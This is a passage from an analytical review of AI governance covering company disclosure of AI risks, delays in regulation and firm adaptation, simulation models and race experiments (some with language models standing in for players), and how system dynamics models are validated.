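This gap also appears within single companies, so it does not come only from a few companies with unusual habits. Alphabet had warned beforehand of the type of risk in 66 per cent of its system failures and in none of its social harms. For Microsoft the figures were 60 per cent and none. Chance does not explain the gap either. When the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents, the expected share of social harms with a prior warning was 29 per cent, compared with an actual share of 1 per cent.

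Allmendinger and colleagues think liability is the most likely reason. People can sue a company that leaks their data, but disinformation harms the public at large, so hardly anyone has a claim. The fraud incidents support this explanation. Platforms have broad legal protection for what their users post, and companies had failed to disclose the relevant risk in 42 per cent of fraud incidents, even though fraud is an obvious danger of AI. But the study covered only disclosures, not costs, so it can't rule out that companies concealed some harms that did affect their finances.

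The law protects investors, so companies may be complying with it even when they leave out social harms. A government that relied on these filings to detect harms would still miss those that nobody can sue over. The figure of one half also makes the companies' disclosure look better than it is, because a single general sentence about AI could count.

Companies can disclose more risks without giving readers more information. Research on cybersecurity found that companies' warnings were associated with later breaches, but that the association weakened after official guidance in 2011 led firms to give such warnings regardless of their exposure. Something similar may be happening with AI. The share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, that named AI as a material risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025. But when an incident matched a risk that a company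 had already disclosed and kept disclosing, the company left the warning unchanged in 45 per cent of cases and made only unspecific changes in another 44 per cent.

### Where rules and scrutiny changed behaviour

Disclosure can make people safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. In another study they cite, AI providers reduced the gaps in their error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. In both cases the public learned about a specific company's performance. A general warning that AI may make mistakes is much less embarrassing to a company, so the results for mines may not carry over to today's AI filings.

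Companies' disclosure of AI risks has improved in some respects. The share of incidents whose risk type a company never disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that harmed groups of people or society, it fell from 85 per cent before 2024 to 3 per cent since. Europe introduced new rules for online platforms and the AI Act during this period, but disclosure of many types of risk rose together after ChatGPT's release, so Allmendinger and colleagues suspect a common cause rather than any single law. Disclosure of social harms hardly improved, with 96 per cent still undisclosed since 2024.

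Legal pressure on a single company has had clearer results. Meta ended face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved its $650 million settlement of an Illinois privacy case. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after a robotaxi accident in October 2023. Neither company could easily have complied by changing a label or a specification, as the cigarette makers and Nvidia had.

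Firms sometimes do more than a rule requires. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled its Mythos and Fable models for everyone after the US government required licences for foreign access to them in 2026. The company could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, especially foreigners working legally in the United States. For a while the offset was negative, meaning that the rule had a larger effect than the government had asked for. Anthropic restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

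## What the simulation models can and cannot show

The US export controls set a slow regulator against firms that kept adapting. Few of the models described so far include both.

| Model | Does harm lead to regulation? | Regulatory delay in months or years? | Do firms adapt? | Fitted to data? | Assumptions varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity and limiter with a delay | Yes | Yes | No | Doubling times only | By formula |
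| Kim | No | Yes | No | Dates and one growth rate | Three scenarios |
| Petillo and colleagues | Yes | Delays, but not measured ones | By lobbying | No | No |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Yes, at once | No | By adopting more or less | No | By formula |
| Gans | Yes, at once | No | No | No | By formula |
| Han and colleagues | No | No | By turning safe or unsafe | No | Yes |
| Alalawi and colleagues | Partly | No | By turning safe or unsafe | No | Some |
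| Gan | No | No | By changing speed | Forecasters' judgements | Yes |
| Fudenberg and Koh | No | No | By changing speed | No | By formula |
| Commey | No | No | Outsiders find substitutes | No | Yes |

"By formula" means that the model has an algebraic solution, so anyone can work out the result for other values.

Two of the models include a measured delay, but their firms do not adapt. In the models where firms do adapt, a rule takes effect either at once or after a delay of no definite length. None of the models uses data on how AI firms have responded to a rule. Petillo and colleagues come closest to including the whole feedback loop.

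A rough calculation shows why the missing combination matters. Suppose that firms undo a share f of every response in the delayed model of capacity and limiter. The gap then obeys:

dG/dt = a·G − (1 − f)·b·G(t − T)

Suppose capacity doubles every six months and the strength of the regulator's reaction, b, is twice the growth rate, a. Without an offset, the longest tolerable delay is 5.2 months. With an offset of 26 per cent, as in Gan's simulated safety rule, it rises to 6.6 months, because adaptation reduces the regulator's overreaction. But with an offset of 62 per cent, the central estimate for the chip controls, the reaction is weaker than the growth rate, and the gap keeps growing however quickly the regulator acts.

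Even this assumes that firms adapt as soon as a rule takes effect. If they needed a year to find a way round it, the rule would look effective at first and then lose its effect, and a regulator might relax just as firms began to adapt.

### A model of public trust

Petillo and colleagues treat public anger as one link between an incident and a rule. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models something close to that link, using two quantities that affect each other: how much people trust the AI systems used in public decisions, and S, how intense the controversies about those systems seem to them.

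A person's trust, T, depends on other people's trust, on the person's own initial attitude and on current controversies, which reduce it. The intensity of controversy is a constant background level plus a memory of earlier events, H, which changes at each step:

H(t + 1) = γH(t) + αT(t) + βS(t)

Here γ is the share of the memory that survives to the next step, and β is how strongly one controversy leads to others. The α term makes controversies more intense when people trust AI more, on the reasoning that they pay more attention when a system they rely on fails. Lai and colleagues call this a modelling choice, not an empirical finding.

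After a shock, trust and controversy return to their usual levels only if a number called the spectral radius is below 1. It is the factor by which a disturbance eventually shrinks or grows at each step. In the simulations it is close to γ + β, so the condition is roughly

γ + β < 1

With γ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, a disturbance loses about a tenth of its size at each step and halves in six or seven steps. If β were 0.49, halving would take nearly 70 steps. If β were above about 0.5, the disturbance would grow without limit.

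The condition does not depend on initial trust, so a highly trusted system can recover from a scandal more slowly than a distrusted one. A single scandal, however large, does not change the condition either, because only a lasting change in how people remember or spread controversies can.

Lai and colleagues did not fit their model to any data, and the model includes neither actual harm nor a regulator. Its time steps don't correspond to weeks or months, so it can't show whether anger over an incident would last long enough for a legislature to pass a law. A quick recovery isn't necessarily good, because people may have stopped complaining without anyone having fixed the problem.

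### People in an AI race

The race models assume that firms copy whichever strategy earns more. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar race. Han also built many of the race models, so this test is not independent.

The main analysis covers 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. A safe move advanced the company by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared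 the prize.

Unsafe moves also carried a risk for whoever won or tied:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of moves that were unsafe

A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, to predict their moves, but it did not.

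The payoffs partly explain the first result. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who does the same will tie and earn 59 units. One unsafe move is enough to win outright, and it raises expected earnings to 103 units if the maximum risk is 60 per cent and to 99 if it is 90 per cent. The higher maximum therefore hardly reduces the reward for getting slightly ahead. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because many people played Unsafe far more than once. Two players who both played Unsafe in all nine rounds could expect 27 units each in the 60 per cent group but only 7 in the 90 per cent group.

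After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. In a simple comparison, this was significantly higher than in the other two groups. But the groups played at different times and differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the low-risk group, compared with 23 and 43 per cent of the other two. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the difference was no longer significant.

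In exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance, a player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had just done so. In the main regressions, the rival's unsafe move would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to between 65 and 70 per cent. The effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in another analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, so some of the apparent imitation may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks.

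The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players' last moves had been safe, people who were behind were more likely to play unsafely. This association was statistically significant in one version of the full regression (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations isolates a cause, since each move depends on everything that came before it.

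### What the race experiment means for penalties

The experiment doesn't directly test a fine, because the setback depended on luck and spared anyone who lost the race, whereas a regulator could fine every unsafe firm. Still, the experiment suggests that increasing an already severe penalty may achieve little as long as one unsafe move can win the race. If people do respond to their rivals, a regulator might achieve more by stopping the first unsafe move, or by letting each firm see that the other is being careful.

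The results also bear on the race models' sharp zones of risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions from an evolutionary model of this game in which players respond strongly to differences in earnings. The model predicts 99 per cent unsafe play when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 98 per cent when it is 60 per cent, and 2 per cent when it is 90 per cent. People's behaviour shows no such drop. Fernández Domingos and Han got a closer fit by making the model's players respond very weakly to earnings. With their best-fitting value, a strategy that earns 10 units more than another has only a 52 per cent chance of being copied. If firms behaved like this, the boundaries between the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones would blur, and a regulator that tried to sanction firms only inside the dilemma zone would have no clear boundary to apply.

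Companies have lawyers, investors and years to plan, so they may behave quite differently from people who play about nine rounds for a bonus of at most £5. The players could see each other's moves at once, and they could not lobby, hide what they were doing or redesign a product. One player's setback harmed nobody else. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a rival, but it provides little evidence of how firms would respond to a slow regulator.

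### Language models as players

Researchers could run far more races, with more players and more kinds of rules, if language models could stand in for people. Pham and colleagues first checked whether a model could follow the game by asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model well behind the leading ones, questions about it. They collected 685 answers.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
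| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could repeat the rules but often failed to track the race. Its moves still looked reasonable, so a researcher who saw only the moves might not have noticed the failure.

Pham and colleagues did not run this check on newer models, which may well do better, but they did compare how seven other models and the human participants played. Average unsafe play over the first five rounds ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with people at 56 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 per cent, but it responded much less to its rival's last move than people did. People also varied more. The researchers grouped similar sequences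 of moves into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, whereas 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

Telling a model to play a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a policy laboratory like the one Paz proposes used such models as its simulated firms, its users could get almost any result by rewording a prompt. The simulation would need checking against real firms before a government relied on it.

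### How people handle delays

The race experiment has no delays, but an older line of research does. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, studied how people play the Beer Distribution Game, the supply-chain exercise mentioned earlier. Sterman proposed that players decide how much to order with a simple rule:

orders = expected sales + m × (stock wanted − stock held) + n × (orders wanted − orders outstanding)

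Here m and n are the shares of each shortfall that the player tries to correct at once. The last term accounts for goods on their way, and people tend to neglect it. Sterman compares this neglect to a hungry diner ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived.

Suppose a shop is 600 items short, deliveries take six weeks, and the manager orders half of the remaining shortage each week on top of replacing normal sales. A manager who counts the orders already placed will have ordered 591 extra items by the time the first delivery arrives. A manager who looks only at the shelves will have ordered 1,800, three times what the shop needed.

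The rule described the players' decisions well. In an earlier experiment of Sterman's, people made investment decisions in a simulated economy, and the same rule explained 85 per cent of the variation on average. In the Beer Distribution Game, most players blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused, which makes the mistake hard to learn from.

Better information about demand doesn't eliminate the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow larger from one company to the next along a supply chain. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all the players how likely each level of customer demand was and removed the usual business reasons for large orders, but the orders still showed the effect.

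These experiments make the overshoot in the delay models more believable. A legislature that kept adding restrictions before earlier ones took effect would be making the same mistake, but the AI rules described above offer no clear example of this. Passing a law takes far more effort than placing an order, and its opponents point out the rules already on their way. An agency that can change a number in its rules every month is more like the shop manager.

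### How modellers test a model

*Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* (Sterman, 1983) argues that nobody will ever thoroughly validate a model and that no single test is enough. Modellers build confidence in a model by testing its structure, parameters, behaviour and policy recommendations.

A structure test compares the parts of a model with what people know about the real system. In *All models are wrong*, Sterman (2002) applies one to DICE, William Nordhaus's influential model of climate change and the economy. In the original version, 36 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions never entered the atmosphere, and the model did not track where they went. The rest gradually moved from the atmosphere into oceans and forests that never filled up. DICE therefore violated conservation of matter and underestimated the warming caused by a given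 amount of emissions. Nordhaus corrected the accounting in a later model, though Sterman still considered that model too optimistic.

Few laws of this kind constrain models of AI governance. One applies to computing power, since a company cannot use the same chip for two things at once. No comparable law governs trust, political pressure or safety knowledge, so a mistake in how a model treats them is harder to catch.

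Modellers also set a quantity to an extreme value and check that the result still makes sense. A complete ban on a technology ought to reduce its use, but in Kim's model the technology spreads just as fast under a ban. In Gan's model, a lab can stop serving customers without losing anything. Nobody should trust either model's results in the range where it fails, though these failures don't make the models useless.

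A model can pass the most familiar test, comparison with past data, and still forecast badly. For example, two models might describe a quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every six months, but in one it keeps growing exponentially and in the other it levels off at 100. After two years the first gives 16 and the second 13.9, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. After five years they give 1,024 and 91. A regulator with only the early data might be unable to tell which model was right, even though each would require a very different policy.

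Sterman thinks a model's results depend more on what the modeller leaves out, and on how the people in the model make decisions, than on the numbers that sensitivity analysis usually varies. Kim's model supports this. None of the date changes considered earlier even doubled the burden, but letting firms offset a quarter of the coverage tripled it. Varying only the dates would have made the model look fairly robust.

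### The dispute over *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), whose authors included Donella Meadows, used a system dynamics computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, it concluded that unless people changed how they used resources, the most likely outcome was a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity". Critics and defenders have argued about the model for more than fifty years.

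Economists objected at once. Bardi's *The Limits to Growth Revisited* (2011) describes a 1973 paper in which Nordhaus called this kind of work "measurements without data". The paper directly targeted an earlier world model by Forrester, but Bardi thinks the attack clearly extended to *The Limits to Growth*. Nordhaus returned to the subject in *Lethal Model 2* (1992). American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* calls *Models of Doom*, by a group at the University of Sussex, the most carefully argued rebuttal.

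Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate* rejected the 1972 team's "fictitious data and dubious methodology", but was also sceptical of writers who expected technology to solve almost everything.

The economist Robert Solow, quoted in Spodek's *Finally, a critic of Limits to Growth*, calls the typical conclusion of such models "more nearly an assumption than a conclusion", because so few steps separate the two. In AI modeling, the same criticism applies to Kim's finding that an early start is worth twice as much as a quick rollout, and to the ceiling on a regulator's delay, which follows in a few lines from the assumption of exponential growth. Such results can still be correct and useful, but the simulation adds no evidence for them, so the debate ought to be about the assumptions.

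Foresight Institute's *Acolytes of neo-Malthusian Apocalypticism* discusses a comparison by Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, who found that statistics from about 1970 to 2000 matched the 1972 projections. Supporters took this as a sign that the world was on course for collapse. But they expected the collapse in the twenty-first century, so the data ended before the disputed part of the projection. As with the two growth curves above, a match during the growth phase doesn't show what comes next.

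Sterman argued that models of oil and mineral supply should include both depletion and the effects of prices and technology. Some economists had treated the supply as unlimited because higher prices lead companies to look for more, while some geologists had calculated when a resource would run out as if prices and technology had no effect. As evidence of depletion, he pointed to US oil production, which had peaked in 1970 and was still falling in 2002 despite better technology. Shale drilling has since taken production well above that peak. A model can therefore include adaptation and still fail to predict how large it will be, which is also the main difficulty in forecasting how AI firms will respond to a rule.

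### False precision

Another common objection is that a simulation turns vague ideas into exact figures that look like knowledge. Petillo and colleagues reply that building their model forced them to make each idea definite enough to calculate with, which left them with a longer list of things they didn't know. Sterman adds that leaving out an important factor because nobody has measured it amounts to assuming that its effect is zero, which is probably the one value known to be wrong.

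People are poor at working out what a diagram of feedback loops implies without simulating it, although a diagram alone would avoid the exact figures. Sterman showed 172 people at MIT's business school a graph of how many shoppers entered and left a store each minute. This problem is simpler than a diagram of loops because it has one stock, the number of shoppers in the store, and no feedback. While 94 per cent could find the minute when most people entered, only 42 per cent could find when the store was fullest and 30 per cent when it was emptiest.

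The reply is convincing for the people who build a model, because they see every guess that went into it, but a minister who reads only the summary does not see those guesses. Moosavihaghighi's *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact* simulates how cheap Chinese AI from DeepSeek could affect the United States. The abstract gives an unemployment rate of 6.5 per cent by 2035 if the government does nothing, and 4.8 per cent if it adopts measures such as a tax on AI. It puts the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, at 0.52 and 0.42 respectively. In the paper's data, the coefficient rose from 0.411 to 0.447 between 2000 and 2024. To reach 0.52 by 2035, it would have to rise more than four times as fast.

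That could happen, but the abstract gives no range for any of these figures, so a reader can't tell whether the gap between 6.5 and 4.8 per cent is larger than the model's likely error. An honest range helps readers judge how far to rely on an estimate. The range for the offset to the chip controls, for example, is 27 to 126 per cent, which is too wide for anyone to rely much on the central estimate.

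### Mechanisms, rankings and forecasts

How much testing a model needs depends on its use. Showing that a mechanism is possible, meaning that certain assumptions produce a certain result, takes the least testing and no data. The present models are well suited to this use. Gan's model shows that labs could speed up when safety research becomes more productive, and the delay equation shows that a stronger response can worsen control when the regulator acts late. Anyone who says these things cannot happen has to reject a specific assumption.

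Ranking policies is harder, because the order has to hold under reasonable changes in the assumptions, and often it does not. Commey's highest-ranked way to release a model was best in fewer than half of the combinations of assumptions tried. Better safety research speeds up the race in Gan's model but favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's. Most of the rankings therefore depend on their assumptions, and they are mainly useful for identifying what a government should measure, such as how quickly firms notice that a rival has abandoned voluntary restraint.

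None of the models supports a forecast of how much harm a rule would prevent or when. No record of AI harm is comparable to the data behind the Covid-19 models, and only a few rules have been in force long enough for firms to respond.

### A test that researchers could run now

Researchers could use the export controls to test whether a model can predict adaptation. They would fit the model to the responses to the October 2022 and October 2023 rules and to the April 2025 halt in H20 sales, then publish its predictions for the rule on renting chips abroad, which took effect in November 2026. Data centres have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences, so there is still time to publish the predictions before the results are in.

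The predictions should concern things outsiders can observe, such as the time between major releases by the Chinese developer Moonshot and the date when somebody documents the first large workaround. Estimates of China's total computing power are too uncertain to use. The researchers would give a range for each prediction and specify in advance what would count as a failure.

The model would also have to predict better than simpler guesses, such as that firms will not adapt at all, or that they will offset this rule as much as they offset the last one. If a simulation with dozens of variables did no better than the second guess, a government could use that guess instead. With only three earlier episodes to fit, the model would need to be small, because one with many adjustable numbers could fit them all perfectly and still fail to predict the next one. A single success could also be luck,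 so researchers would need to repeat the test with other rules, such as the EU's high-risk requirements in December 2027.

A laboratory experiment could test the combination missing from the table. Fernández Domingos and Han's game could include a regulator who fines unsafe players either at once or three rounds later, and players could pay to make an unsafe move look safe. Comparing the immediate-fine and delayed-fine groups would show how delay changes the offset, at least among people playing for small stakes. The study would need at least 135 people in each group, and probably more because they play in pairs, to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the difference between the 10 and 60 per cent groups.
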